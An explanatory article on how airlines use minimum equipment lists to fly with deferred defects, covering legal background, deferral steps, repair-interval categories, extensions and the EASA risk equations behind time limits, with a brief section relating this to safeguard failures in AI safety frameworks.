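# Minimum equipment lists: how airlines fly with deferred defects, and what this offers AI safeguard rules

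## What a minimum equipment list is

A minimum equipment list (MEL) is an operator's own approved list of the items on an aircraft that may be inoperative at take-off, with conditions and time limits attached. The operator is the airline or other organisation that flies the aircraft and is responsible for its condition. By default, the law requires everything on board to work, but equipment breaks frequently, often at airports with no spare part and no mechanic free to fit one. When a listed item fails, the MEL lets the operator legally put off the repair, known as deferring the defect, and keep flying the aircraft until the time limit runs out.

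### The legal default

Before a new type of aircraft enters service, a regulator examines the design and issues a type certificate for it. To count as airworthy, every aircraft of that type must then match the certified design and be in a condition for safe operation. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), states in its guidance for airlines and charter companies, *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), that flying with one inoperative instrument is therefore illegal, whether or not the fault is dangerous, unless that instrument is on the operator's approved list.

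In June 1985, answering a query from the manufacturer Beech Aircraft, the FAA ruled that all installed equipment, including optional extras, must function as designed on all operations unless an approved MEL provides otherwise. The FAA's *Minimum Equipment List (MEL) Requirements* (1991), a later change to the regulations, notes that charter companies with single-engine aircraft were not allowed to use an MEL in those years, so any optional instrument they installed had to work on every flight. The FAA thought this might have led some of them to put off buying equipment that would have made their flying safer or more efficient.

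Prentice, a lawyer and licensed mechanic, gives an example of the default in *MEL Magic* (1998). (He dates the ruling to 1986, a year later than the FAA's own record.) A technician at an air ambulance company could not find a new flap motor for a twin-engined Cessna. He knew that the aircraft could take off and fly without flaps, so he did not ground it. He told the pilot and wrote in the maintenance record that the flaps were inoperative and needed a motor. An inspector read the entry during a routine check and took action against the company, the pilot and the technician, and the company paid a fine. Prentice thought the doctrine excessive, because pilots and operators had made such judgments themselves for years and, in his view, had made them well. The story is a single second-hand anecdote, but it follows the FAA's legal reasoning.

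An item counts as inoperative if it fails to do its job or does not work consistently within its approved limits. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *MELs for Corporate and Business Aircraft Guide Deferred-maintenance Decisions* (2002), this includes a needle that fluctuates or a gauge that sticks, and a mechanic cannot close the pilot's report by writing that the fault did not recur on the ground.

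An MEL provides an exception to the default because US law treats an approved list as an approved change to the type design, which the aircraft has to match. When the FAA proposed to spell this out for airlines, the trade bodies for airlines and manufacturers worried that every new entry would require the aircraft to be certified again. The FAA wrote into the rule that it would not. An aircraft flying under its MEL is in a legitimate but temporary design configuration. This holds only while the operator meets every condition in the entry. If a mechanic skips one, the aircraft is no longer airworthy and the flight is as unlawful as it would have been without a list.

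### Why an aircraft can be safe with something broken

The FAA has used the same two examples for decades. An aircraft that stays out of icing conditions does not need its de-icing equipment, and an aircraft that flies only by day does not need a landing light. In both cases, the aircraft can fly because the flight does not use the broken item, not because there is a spare.

Redundancy in the stricter sense means something else on board can do the job. Designers give aircraft several layers of it, and the usual official argument for MELs is that the equipment still working can provide an acceptable level of safety. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a simple example from the master list for the Beech Super King Air 200, a small twin-engined aircraft. The electric elevator trim, a motor that helps hold the nose at the right angle, may be inoperative as long as the manual trim still works,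 which a mechanic must confirm before the aircraft flies.

Sometimes a restriction on the flight can make up for missing equipment. Hessburg (2000), in *Minimum Equipment Lists*, gives the example of an airliner whose cabin will not pressurise. It can still fly safely, but only at a pressure altitude of 10,000 feet or less, or with extra oxygen for the people on board.

In all these cases the safety argument depends on the weather, the manual trim or the altitude, as well as on the broken part. Entries in an MEL therefore carry provisos, which are conditions the operator must meet before the aircraft may fly with the item inoperative. A list of tolerable faults without provisos would be much less safe because, for example, a dead landing light is harmless at noon but a problem at dusk. For some equipment, no proviso is enough. The FAA holds that oil pressure and temperature gauges must work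 on every flight unless the crew has another approved way to monitor the engine's condition.

### The master list and the operator's list

Each operator bases its minimum equipment list (MEL) on the master minimum equipment list (MMEL) for the aircraft type, which the manufacturer normally proposes and the regulator approves. Under the international definitions, reproduced in *Minimum Equipment List (MEL)* on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the MMEL identifies items that "individually may be unserviceable" at the start of a flight. The operator's MEL must conform to the MMEL or be more restrictive.

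An operator can therefore make its MEL stricter than the master list, by shortening a time limit, adding a condition or leaving an item out, but it cannot add a permission that the master list lacks. An MEL also cannot override the operating rules, the limits in the flight manual, or an airworthiness directive, which is a regulator's order about an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft.

Operators have good reasons to differ from the master list and from one another. A master list covers every aircraft of a type, wherever it flies. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 ORO.MLR.105(a) Minimum equipment list*, mentions an operator's aircraft configuration, its routes, and the airports where it has spare parts and mechanics. An airline that flies to remote islands might sensibly require repairs before departure that a short-haul airline with a hangar at each end of the route could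 leave until the evening.

A minimum equipment list sets out which items on an aircraft may be broken when it flies, how many of each, and on what terms. The name is slightly misleading, because it sounds like a list of what must work. Any item related to airworthiness that is not on the list must work. Wings, rudders, flaps, engines and landing gear are never listed, because an aircraft obviously needs them. Items left off because nobody thought of them must also work. An operator that wants relief for such an item has to apply for an addition to the master list, and meanwhile a failure grounds the aircraft. An oversight therefore costs the airline money before it puts anyone at risk, and whoever wants an exception has to argue for it.

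An MEL governs dispatch, the formal release of an aircraft for a particular flight. It applies to faults found before take-off; after that, the crew follows the flight manual and its emergency procedures. Before the 1991 rule, the FAA proposed that pilots have direct access to the MEL both before and during flight. The airlines' trade association replied that pilots were not trained to use the lists and could always ask by radio. The pilots' union wanted direct access and did not think a phone call was good enough. The FAA kept the requirement for access before take-off, reasoning that a crew responsible for the flight must be able to see for itself whether the aircraft is fit to go, but dropped the requirement for access during flight. Hessburg notes that a captain may still insist on the repair of any listed item before flying, even when the MEL permits departure.

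### Missing parts and broken reading lamps

The configuration deviation list is one of two arrangements that are easy to confuse with the MEL. It lists external, nonstructural parts of the aircraft, such as a small panel or fairing, that may be missing in flight, whereas an inoperative item under an MEL normally has to stay on the aircraft. For each missing part, it gives the flight restriction, or the fuel or performance penalty, that the operator must include in its planning. People in the industry used to call it the "missing parts list", after parts found to be missing when an aircraft landed. The manufacturer writes it, and the FAA treats it as a separate document even when an operator attaches it to the MEL.

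The other arrangement is for items unrelated to safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows master lists to leave out equipment for the convenience, comfort or entertainment of passengers, such as galley equipment, film and stereo systems and overhead reading lamps (EASA, 2014). These items are the only exception to the rule that anything absent from the list must work.

American operators handle such items through a programme for nonessential equipment and furnishings, which the FAA approves as part of the operator's arrangements for its MEL. Inspectors ask eight questions about an item, including whether any rule requires it, whether it could cause fire or smoke, whether it could get in the way in an emergency, and whether the crew would have to consider it again on each flight. An item does not qualify if its fault has an unknown effect on safety and nobody can trace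 the cause. Operators also may not use the programme for a component of a system on the MEL if the MEL gives no relief for that component. Some items that look nonessential do not count as such, and the FAA specifically names the ashtray on the outside of the lavatory door.

### How the lists came about

The idea entered American airline rules in 1953 with the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Scheduled Interstate Air Carrier Certification and Operation Rules*, which required an aircraft's instruments and equipment to be operable before take-off. If something failed on the way, the pilot was to follow the airline's manual. The government could approve procedures in that manual for continuing past a scheduled terminal if it found that "literal compliance with this requirement is not necessary in the interest of safety". EASA describes the basis of MELs in current European law in nearly the same words.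 The landing-light example also has a precedent in the 1953 rule, which required two landing lights on aircraft operated at night but did not include them in its list of equipment for all operations.

According to Hessburg, from the mid-1950s the individual government inspectors assigned to each airline largely controlled the lists, relying on their own knowledge of the aircraft. Two airlines with the same model could end up with different lists because one inspector was cautious and the other lenient, and an airline that discovered its competitor had easier terms would complain of favouritism. By the mid-1960s the FAA had taken central control and begun to publish a master list for each large aircraft type.

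The 1953 date is well established, because the text of the rule survives and the FAA's history in the 1991 rule agrees with it. The date for the master lists is less certain and rests on Hessburg. The trade journal AVM Magazine says the MEL itself was introduced in the late 1960s, after a period in which operators and regulators negotiated over dispatch. This account seems to describe the same change from negotiation to standard lists, but dates it a little later and wrongly treats it as the MEL's origin.

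The FAA later extended MELs to commuter and charter companies with multi-engine aircraft, in 1978, and to corporate and private flying, in 1988. The 1988 change came after several company flight departments with airliner-type aircraft had petitioned for exemptions. Single-engine charter aircraft were not included until 1991, partly, the FAA explained, because they are simpler and have less redundancy on which to base a list. Looser rules still apply to many small private aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that in Canada, if an aircraft has no approved list, the pilot decides whether it is fit to fly, subject to the equipment requirements of the regulations and the manufacturer.

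### What the lists are for

The purpose is economic, and regulators acknowledge this. In EASA's specimen preamble, a model text for the opening pages of a master list, the stated aim is to improve the use of aircraft and so provide "more convenient and economic air transportation for the public". The same paragraph includes an acceptable level of safety as a limit on what the list may allow. Hessburg cites FAA figures for 1994 that put the cost of delays at $2.5 billion for airlines and $7.0 billion for passengers. Those totals cover delays of every kind, so they show why airlines care about punctuality but give little indication of how much MELs save.

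The lists may also improve safety indirectly. Pilots and mechanics judge a fault against the same list, and operators have one less reason to avoid fitting useful optional equipment. But the UK CAA's *GM3 NCO.GEN.155 Minimum equipment list* calls the MEL an "alleviating document", says that dispatching aircraft with inoperative equipment is undesirable, and asks operators to keep such flying to a minimum.

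### Safeguards on AI systems

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question. A safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm, such as a misuse filter, an access limit or a security control. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it requires at each level of model capability. Safeguards can fail, or need switching off for repair, while the system is in use. If the framework has no provision for that, the developer must either withdraw the system or run it in breach of its own policy. Someone then has to decide which to do, for how long, and whether to record the decision.

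## How a defect is deferred, step by step

Suppose one of an airliner's two autopilots disconnects in flight on the morning of 26 January and will not re-engage. In the air, the crew follows the flight manual, not the MEL. After the aircraft lands, the airline finds that it has no spare at that airport, and the aircraft is due to leave again in an hour. Before it leaves, someone has to repair the autopilot or defer the repair.

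### Recording and identifying the fault

At 10 a.m. the pilot describes the fault in the technical log, the aircraft's running record of defects and repairs. The repair interval, the longest time an item may stay inoperative, is counted from the date of this entry. Both the FAA and EASA define the "day of discovery" as the calendar day on which somebody records the malfunction. A crew that notices a fault on Monday and writes it up on Tuesday therefore gives the airline an extra day to repair it.

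The log entry also informs the next crew. US federal regulations (eCFR) require the aircraft records available to the pilot to describe the inoperative equipment. NATA's *Aircraft Maintenance & System Technology Committee Best Practices* (2024), a guide from a US trade body for aviation businesses, says a qualified mechanic must then either repair the item or deactivate and placard it before the aircraft flies again.

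EASA's model preamble for master lists calls for "sufficient fault identification" before a deferral. Mechanics must know which item on the list has failed, but they do not have to find the root cause, which might take as long as the repair. For example, an autopilot may stop working because of its own fault or one in the flight director, which displays steering commands to the pilot. On some highly integrated aircraft, the autopilot cannot work without the flight director. The two have separate entries, and if one failure disables both, the operator has to meet the conditions of both entries. Under the guidance in EASA's *ORO.MLR.100 Operations manual* (2014), the opening pages of an MEL should therefore explain how to trace a failure to its origin, as far as needed to apply the list correctly.

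The mechanic can now look up the item in the MEL. MELs normally follow a numbering system that the US airlines' trade association first published in 1956, in which chapter 22 covers automatic flight and chapter 23 covers communications. If a safety-related item has no entry, the aircraft stays on the ground. The FAA's *Policy Letter 34 Minimum Equipment List Revision 5 Requirements* (2024), a notice to inspectors, states that the standard preamble grants no relief, so permission to fly has to come from an entry.

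### What an entry contains

EASA's *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Master Minimum Equipment List (CS-MMEL)* (2025) includes model entries that manufacturers can adapt when they draft a master list. The model for autopilots has these two rows for commercial air transport, with the conditions shortened here:

| Item | Repair interval category | Number installed | Number required for dispatch | Remarks or exceptions |
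|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22-10-1B Autopilot | C | – | 1 | (M) (O) Any autopilot beyond the first may be inoperative, provided that (a) the operator has deactivated it, and (b) the intended operation does not require it. |
| 22-10-1C Autopilot | B | – | 0 | (M) (O) May be inoperative, provided that (a) the operator has considered any extra crew workload, (b) single-pilot flights take place under visual flight rules, (c) the operator has deactivated the autopilot, and (d) the intended operation does not require it. |

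The item column gives the equipment's name and number. One item can have several rows, and the operator picks the one that fits the aircraft's condition and the kind of flying.

The category column shows how long the operator may wait before repairing the item. Category B allows three days and category C allows ten.

The next two columns are "number installed", which is how many the aircraft normally has, and "number required for dispatch", which is how many must work before it leaves. A dash means the number varies, because the model entry covers every type of aircraft. The MEL for the airliner in the example would show two autopilots installed. With one working, the airline can use the first row and has ten days to repair the other. If the second autopilot failed on 30 January, only the second row would apply, and the airline would have until the end of 2 February to get at least one working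 again.

The remarks column contains the permission and its provisos. It may also contain notes, which help the user but are not conditions. The symbol (M) means that a maintenance procedure applies, and (O) means that an operational procedure applies.

The provisos in the second row reflect what the crew loses. Pilots can fly much as usual with one autopilot left, but with none they have to fly by hand for the whole trip. The operator must therefore consider their workload, and a pilot flying alone must stay under visual flight rules, which means weather good enough to fly by looking outside. EASA adds that some single-pilot operators may have to fly only by day, depending on how much they routinely rely on the autopilot. The model is more generous outside commercial air transport, where a private operator gets ten days even with no working autopilot, subject only to the conditions about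 deactivation and the intended operation.

EASA has another row for an autopilot that has lost only some of its functions. The autopilot can stay in use for up to ten days if it can still hold a heading and an altitude, and if the operator has considered the workload and deactivated the faulty functions where necessary.

Some provisos refer to other equipment, and their wording determines whether anyone must check it. If an entry requires only that another item be "operative", the operator may assume that it works unless someone has reported a fault. If the entry requires the operator to verify that the item is operative but gives no interval for the check, EASA requires it only once, at the time of deferral.

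An entry can also require the operator to treat working equipment as broken. Under EASA's model entry for cabin storage, an airline may secure a faulty overhead bin shut and mark it "DO NOT USE". Any emergency equipment inside then counts as inoperative, because nobody can reach it, and the airline has to check the entries for that equipment too. A broken latch can therefore ground an aircraft if the bin contains something that must be available on every flight.

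### Why the FAA rejects vague provisos

Master lists are often deliberately general, but the FAA does not accept the same generality in an operator's own MEL. Its inspectors cannot approve wordings such as "May be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use" or "As required by 14 CFR", which refers to the entire volume of US aviation regulations.

The FAA illustrates the point with distance measuring equipment, a radio aid that shows how far the aircraft is from a ground station. The master list permits it to be inoperative "as required by 14 CFR". Acceptable wording in an operator's MEL would permit this provided the flight stays below flight level 240, or about 24,000 feet. A pilot at the gate can check a planned altitude against that limit in seconds. With the general wording, the pilot would have to work out which regulation applied and what it required, probably with passengers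 already on board. An inspector can also check afterwards whether the crew kept to a specific limit.

The FAA's *N 8900.748* (2025), another notice to inspectors, covers private and corporate operators, who must also replace the general phrase with the specific regulation or the actual limits. Where a proviso requires "alternate procedures", EASA similarly requires the operator to write them before the authority approves the MEL, so a crew cannot improvise them.

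The model autopilot entry contains general wording of this kind. A proviso that the operator has "considered" the crew's workload would be easy to satisfy on paper, so EASA wants the master list to make it specific, for example by setting a maximum number of flights or a maximum flight length. The proviso that the intended operation does not require the autopilot also needs more detail, because whether the autopilot is required depends on the airline's routes and approvals.

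An operator can leave a procedure out of the MEL and refer instead to a maintenance manual that the FAA has approved or accepted. It may later change the procedure in that manual without having the MEL approved again. This saves paperwork, but the steps a mechanic follows today may differ from the ones the FAA looked at when it approved the entry.

### Deactivation, placard and crew procedures

The airline now has to meet the conditions. An (M) procedure is a maintenance task that someone must complete before the aircraft flies with the item inoperative. For the autopilot, the procedure must ensure that the faulty unit will not engage during the flight. An autopilot that engages unexpectedly could be more dangerous than none, and EASA asks for safeguards against erratic behaviour if the design does not allow full deactivation. NATA also warns that deactivating one system should not reduce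 the performance of any other equipment, so a mechanic who pulls a circuit breaker has to know what else it powers.

Mechanics normally carry out (M) procedures, though an operator can train and authorise other staff for some of them. The FAA reserves for maintenance personnel the tasks that need specialised skill, tools or test equipment. The operator remains responsible for the work, whoever does it.

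The faulty autopilot stays on board, and the mechanic then attaches a placard, or label, to let crews and other mechanics know that it is inoperative. Where practical, a placard goes next to the control or indicator for the inoperative item, which in this case would be the autopilot switch.

An (O) procedure is an operational step in planning or flying with the item inoperative. Flight crews carry out most of them, but dispatchers and loading staff may also be involved. For example, if a satellite navigation unit fails, a dispatcher may have to plan the flight along conventional airways. The (O) procedure for the autopilot lists restrictions on operations that need a specific approval, such as landing in low visibility or flying in high-altitude airspace where aircraft have less vertical separation.

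The two kinds of procedure differ in how often they apply. Under EASA's guidance, a mechanic normally deactivates an item once, before the first flight with the defect. Maintenance checks may have to be repeated at intervals set in the entry. The flight crew normally performs or acknowledges the (O) procedure before every flight. If the autopilot stays broken for ten days, dozens of pilots may have to do so, which is one reason the placard and the log entry matter.

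### Release and acceptance

In US airline operations, a dispatcher issues a release that sets out the conditions for a particular flight. The FAA wants the release to include the MEL information and the flight plan to reflect any limits from the deferral. It lists 19 examples of such limits, including altitude, weight, fuel, weather, cargo and electrical power. If the mechanic defers the autopilot after the release has been issued, someone must amend the release. The dispatcher may find that the flight can no longer go because of its planned route or the expected weather at its destination, even though the autopilot entry permits dispatch in general.

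The crew also has to accept the aircraft. EASA requires this before any operation with an inoperative item, and says the operator must still decide whether the aircraft is safe to fly, even when it meets the MEL's conditions. In the US, the operator, the captain and the dispatcher are all responsible for releasing the aircraft in an airworthy condition.

This judgement is most important when an aircraft has several defects at once, because the list might permit a flight with each defect alone even though the combination makes it unwise. Manufacturers try to allow for combinations when they write a master list, but EASA acknowledges that they probably miss some. The operator must consider how the inoperative items affect one another, how much work they add for the crew, and what would happen if something else failed during the flight.

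### Failures after pushback and after take-off

The sequence is harder to follow when the autopilot fails after the aircraft has left the gate. In the US, the MEL applies until the pilot applies power for take-off. If an item fails during pushback or taxi, the flight may not continue as dispatched, and the captain has to contact the dispatcher and the maintenance department. There are three possible outcomes:

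- The aircraft returns for repair, because the item is not on the MEL or because its failure could make this flight unsafe, for example in the expected weather.
- The aircraft returns so that staff can carry out the (M) or (O) procedures.
- The crew completes the deferral without returning to the gate, using procedures that the FAA has approved for this purpose and working with the dispatcher and maintenance staff.

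The last option saves the most time, so the FAA limits it. Maintenance staff may not guide the pilots by radio through troubleshooting beyond the approved procedures. If the entry calls for a mechanic's inspection, a mechanic must complete it before the aircraft takes off. If the defect affects altitude, performance, weight or fuel, the dispatcher must recalculate the flight plan and issue a new or amended release.

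European rules leave more to the captain. A flight begins under these rules when the aircraft first moves under its own power in preparation for take-off, so a failure while a tug is pushing it back counts as happening before the flight. For a failure between that first movement and the start of the take-off, EASA makes any decision to continue "subject to pilot judgement and good airmanship". The captain may consult the MEL first but does not have to. The operator must include guidance on such failures in its MEL, which limits the difference in practice. Even so, a European captain can lawfully decide alone, while an American captain has to share the decision with people on the ground.

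Under both systems, the MEL no longer applies to a flight after take-off, but someone must repair or defer the item before the next flight.

### Counting the days

American and European lists use the same four categories of repair interval. The count starts the day after the defect is discovered. In the FAA's example, a defect is recorded at 10 a.m. on 26 January, so day one is 27 January. A category B item must be repaired by the end of 29 January and a category C item by the end of 5 February. The table adds category D, calculated the same way for a non-leap year, and the effect of one full extension.

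| Category | Repair interval | Last day for repair | Last day after one full extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | As stated in the entry | Depends on the entry | No standard extension |
| B | 3 days | 29 January | 1 February |
| C | 10 days | 5 February | 15 February |
| D | 120 days | 26 May | 23 September |

The FAA describes three days as 72 hours, but the operator usually gets more because the count starts at the midnight after the defect is recorded. If the defect is recorded at 10 a.m., the operator also has the remaining 14 hours of that day, for a total of 86 hours. If the pilot makes the entry just after midnight, the operator has almost four full days. The operator may count in local time or in Coordinated Universal Time.

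Category A is for items that need their own limit, which is not necessarily shorter than the limits in other categories. EASA, for example, has a category A entry that allows an aircraft to fly with an out-of-date navigation database for up to ten days, the same as category C. Unlike category C, however, category A does not qualify for the standard extension. Other category A limits depend on use instead of dates. EASA allows some aircraft to make two flights without a working high-frequency radio if satellite voice equipment can replace it. An aircraft with an incomplete emergency medical kit may fly to a place where the operator can restock it, within two days.

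When a category A limit is set in calendar days or flight days, the day of discovery does not count. A flight day is a day on which the aircraft begins at least one flight, so days in the hangar do not count toward a flight-day limit. When the limit is set in flights or flight hours, the count begins as soon as the operator defers the item.

Category D is for equipment that the crew can easily do without. EASA allows an item in this category only if its absence does not add to the crew's workload, the crew does not routinely rely on it, and the crew's training and habits do not depend on it. Most are optional extras, such as headsets beyond the one each pilot needs.

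### Extending the interval

If the airline still has no replacement autopilot on 5 February, it may be able to extend the interval. In the US, an operator with the usual authorisation can extend a category B or C interval once, without asking the FAA first. The extension cannot be longer than the original interval, and the operator should notify its local FAA office within 24 hours of approving it. The FAA can withdraw the privilege if an operator is clearly abusing it. Any further extension, or any extension of a category A or D interval, needs the FAA's agreement.

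In Europe, the operator may extend category B, C and D intervals once under a procedure that its national authority has approved. EASA's model preamble includes such an extension only if the manufacturer has shown, during the review of the master list, that the aircraft would remain acceptably safe for the longer period. European law, as EASA publishes it, sets six conditions:

- The extension must fall within the scope of the master list.
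- It can be no longer than the interval in the operator's own MEL.
- The operator may use it only when events beyond its control have prevented the repair, and not as a normal way of managing defects.
- The operator must have set out who is responsible for controlling extensions.
- It must notify the authority.
- It must have a plan to complete the repair as early as possible.

EASA's main example of an acceptable reason is a shortage of parts from the manufacturer. The UK retains the same conditions in the CAA's *ORO.MLR.105 Minimum equipment list*. The CAA's *AMC1 ORO.MLR.105(f) Minimum equipment list* also requires the operator to train the people who can authorise extensions and to list them by name and position.

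The European and British rules allow extensions for one more category of defect than the American rules, and they give operators longer to inform the regulator. An operator normally has a month to report an extension, though its approved procedure may set a different deadline. The report must describe the defect and explain why the operator did not repair it in time, which is more detail than the FAA asks for in its guidance. But a category C extension lasts at most ten days, so the regulator may learn of it only after it has ended. The FAA gets notice within 24 hours, so it has a chance to intervene while the extension is still running.

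A European or British operator's own MEL may be stricter than the master list. If events beyond the operator's control prevent it from complying with its MEL, it can also ask the authority for permission to operate under the master list's terms instead. The authority decides case by case, and the operator needs a plan to return to its normal MEL as soon as possible. Without this option, an airline might hesitate to adopt stricter limits than the law requires, because it could be stuck with them when a part is late.

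### Tracking the deferral until repair

To repair a deferred defect, an operator must get the part, a mechanic with the right skills, a hangar and the aircraft in the same place before the deadline. The FAA therefore authorises an operator to use an MEL only if the operator has an MEL management programme. The programme must include a way to track when the operator deferred and repaired each item, a plan for staff, facilities and materials, a process for making sure parts are available, a procedure for controlling extensions, and a description of who does what, by job title.

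Supervisors must review the number of deferred items on each aircraft, which helps them notice when an aircraft is accumulating defects, even if each defect is within its limit. The FAA's guidance on these programmes does not set a maximum number, so the operator has to decide how many is too many. For each deferred item, supervisors also review the reason for any delay, how long it has lasted and when they expect the repair. In the example, the record might show that the airline deferred the autopilot repair on 26 January, the replacement is on order and mechanics expect to fit it on 3 February. If the supplier then postpones delivery to 8 February, the airline can see several days ahead that it will need another source, an extension or a different aircraft.

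EASA does not allow operators to use the MEL to leave an item unrepaired indefinitely, even if they do not use it. An operator that wants to leave it that way must have the aircraft modified under an approved procedure, which turns the temporary exception into a permanent design change.

The autopilot's deferral ends when mechanics complete the repair and record it. The aircraft can then fly without the restrictions that came with the entry. If the interval and any extension run out first, the aircraft may not fly again under the MEL until the autopilot works.

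## How regulators decide what may be broken, and for how long

An airline that defers an autopilot repair for ten days relies on a judgement made long before the fault occurred. The manufacturer had to justify the autopilot's entry in the master minimum equipment list (MMEL), and the regulator accepted the justification. In Europe anyone can follow this reasoning, because EASA publishes its test for proposed entries and the equations behind some of the time limits. According to EASA's list of amendments, the 2025 revision changed some individual entries but not the test or the equations.

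The test requires an aircraft flying with a listed item broken to keep "an acceptable level of safety". EASA judges this against the overall intent of the certification requirements for the type and the operating rules, so an aircraft may fall short of the exact wording of a requirement if something else makes up for the loss. EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2011-11* (2012) records the arguments over the draft test. Dassault Aviation, a French manufacturer, wanted the rules to say clearly that a master list provides an alternative to the level of safety in the design code. EASA agreed and added guidance on the point.

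### What the manufacturer has to consider

For each item, the manufacturer must take four factors into account:

- how far the loss of the item reduces what the aircraft can do, or its safety margins
- how much the loss adds to the crew's workload or makes the crew less efficient
- what would happen during take-off, flight and landing if the next thing to fail were the one that did most harm, known as the next worst failure
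- what would happen if the aircraft met the outside event that the item guards against, such as a fire, a lightning strike or a bird strike.

Even if nothing else goes wrong on a flight, a deferred defect can reduce what the aircraft can do and add to the crew's work. EASA accepts effects that the design rules would class as minor, meaning a slight loss of capability or margin, or slightly more work for the crew. But the manufacturer cannot simply copy the class from the original certification. A failure that surprises the crew in flight may count as major until they have reconfigured the system by hand, but may matter much less if they know about it before departure. Conversely, a fault with minor effects for the rest of one flight can tire crews if they have to work around it for several days, and the manufacturer may then have to restrict the aircraft to daytime flying.

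The manufacturer finds the next worst failure by assuming that the item is already broken and working out which further failure would be most dangerous. EASA gives the example of aircraft on which the pilot responds to a complete electrical failure by switching on emergency power, which supplies only the number one radio. If that radio was already broken at departure, the crew would have no radio. The master list for these aircraft must therefore not allow the number one radio to be inoperative, even though the number two radio is adequate on a normal flight. The restriction would be unnecessary on aircraft whose emergency supply can power either radio.

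The 2011 draft went further and ruled out relief for equipment that the crew needs in an emergency procedure or that runs on emergency power. Airbus objected that a system may draw on the emergency supply only because it is close to the wiring. EASA turned the ban into guidance. Since EASA's *Regular update of CS-MMEL and CS-GEN-MMEL* (2020), a manufacturer can obtain relief for an item on emergency power by showing, through flight tests or analysis, that the crew can still complete the procedure and that the procedure is no more complicated than before.

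In a separate dispute about the outside event, the Canadian regulator, Transport Canada, wanted manufacturers to consider it in combination with the next failure. It pointed out that losing part of the ice protection may be harmless in clear air but dangerous in icing conditions. EASA replied that icing is a normal condition for an aircraft approved to fly in it. The manufacturer must therefore assume icing from the start, and may have to prohibit flights into it while the item is broken. For rarer events, the manufacturer considers the next failure and the event separately. If part of the fire protection is out of action, it considers what happens if the rest fails, and then what happens if there is a fire while the rest still works. This part of the test does not cover a fire during which the rest also fails. Leaving out that combination is reasonable if the fire and the failure are rare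 and unrelated, but much less so if a fire can damage the remaining equipment.

An aircraft may normally fly with a broken item only if neither the next worst failure nor the outside event would combine with it to produce a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition. Catastrophic usually means losing the aircraft with many deaths. Hazardous means a severe loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few of the people on board.

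### Four ways to restore safety

If the loss of an item would leave the aircraft below the acceptable level, the manufacturer can propose provisos to make up for it. EASA recognises four means, which manufacturers can combine:

- Limits on operation. A helicopter that has lost its radio altimeter with voice warning may fly for at most six hours over water, all within 24 hours of the discovery, and may not cruise over water below 500 feet.
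- Transfer of the function to other equipment. The cockpit loudspeaker may be inoperative if every required crew member in the cockpit has a working headset and there is a spare within reach.
- Operational procedures. If a navigation database is out of date, the operator checks its positions and radio frequencies against current information before each flight.
- Maintenance procedures. If the system that monitors tyre pressure fails, mechanics check the tyres another way. This entry is new in the 2025 revision.

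Most of these measures replace a machine with human attention. For example, if the crew can hear warnings only through headsets, at least one member must wear one for the whole flight. EASA therefore accepts a transfer of function or a new operational procedure only if the change in workload and training remains acceptable, which a manufacturer can test in a simulator.

The draft test also required manufacturers to evaluate how complex the procedures were. Airbus wanted this removed because it thought avoiding grounded aircraft was what mattered, and that the evaluation would not change what a manufacturer proposed. EASA took the requirement out of the rule and put a similar one in the guidance, which has less legal force. This concession mattered because a procedure that looks sound on paper can still be too awkward for a mechanic to carry out correctly at a gate at night.

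### When numbers are required

Every entry needs a written safety assessment, but most do not need a probability calculation. EASA requires the calculation when an item meets two criteria. First, the item plays a part in a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition whose severity the provisos do not reduce. Second, flying without the item leaves the aircraft one failure away from a hazardous condition, or one or two failures away from a catastrophic one. Manufacturers identify these items with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

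A manufacturer may also use a calculation to justify an entry that is normally banned because it would leave the aircraft a single failure from disaster. Transport Canada objected strongly. The European design code for large aeroplanes does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, and the Canadians saw no reasonable argument for letting an operator dispatch an aircraft in a state that its designers had to rule out. They added that the wording came from an international working group that had meant it only for older designs, certified before the code contained that rule. EASA kept the option because some aircraft types have no such rule in their certification basis and others, such as helicopters with a single rotor transmission, need exceptions. In its reply, EASA did not explain why the option should also be open to a new airliner.

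The working group was part of an advisory committee to the FAA, and its members disagreed about how much to rely on numerical analysis. The FAA's *Transport Airplane and Engine (TAE) Issues Area Meeting Minutes* (2008) record that Doug Kihm of Boeing thought the group was about to make probability analysis compulsory for master lists. An FAA official answered that the group only wanted a policy for manufacturers that chose to use it. Another Boeing representative warned that the approach could lead to certifying aircraft to fly regularly with broken equipment, which would defeat the purpose of a master list. No airline took part in the group's work. The group eventually reached a consensus on master lists, and EASA describes its own rule as consistent with the group's recommendation.

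### The time limit

The design target for a catastrophic failure condition is an average probability of at most one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The probability is higher while an important item is broken, but the aircraft can still meet the target on average if it spends only a small part of its life in that state. This is the basis for the time limit on repairs.

Let FR be the rate at which the item fails per flight hour, and let T be the number of flight hours an aircraft may fly before the repair. Let PF be the probability per flight hour of the catastrophic condition while the item is out of action. Across a large fleet, every flight hour produces FR new failures on average, and each leads to at most T hours of flying without the item. The fleet therefore spends a fraction FR × T of its flying time in the weaker state. The risk in that state is PF, so its contribution to the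 average is:

FR × T × PF

This must not exceed 10⁻⁹, which gives the longest permissible time:

T ≤ 10⁻⁹ / (PF × FR)

EASA uses the same equation. Under its guidance, if PF is 10⁻⁷, the fleet can spend at most 1% of its operating time in that configuration, since 10⁻⁹ divided by 10⁻⁷ is 0.01. Strictly, the average should also include the risk when everything works, but EASA leaves it out because it assumes this risk is far below 10⁻⁹.

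The same method applies to hazardous conditions, with a target 100 times less strict. EASA also sets an objective and a ceiling for the risk while the item is broken:

| Probability per flight hour | Catastrophic condition | Hazardous condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet average target | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Objective with the item inoperative | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Ceiling with the item inoperative | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
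| Longest time before repair, in flight hours | 10⁻⁹ / (PF × FR) | 10⁻⁷ / (PF × FR) |

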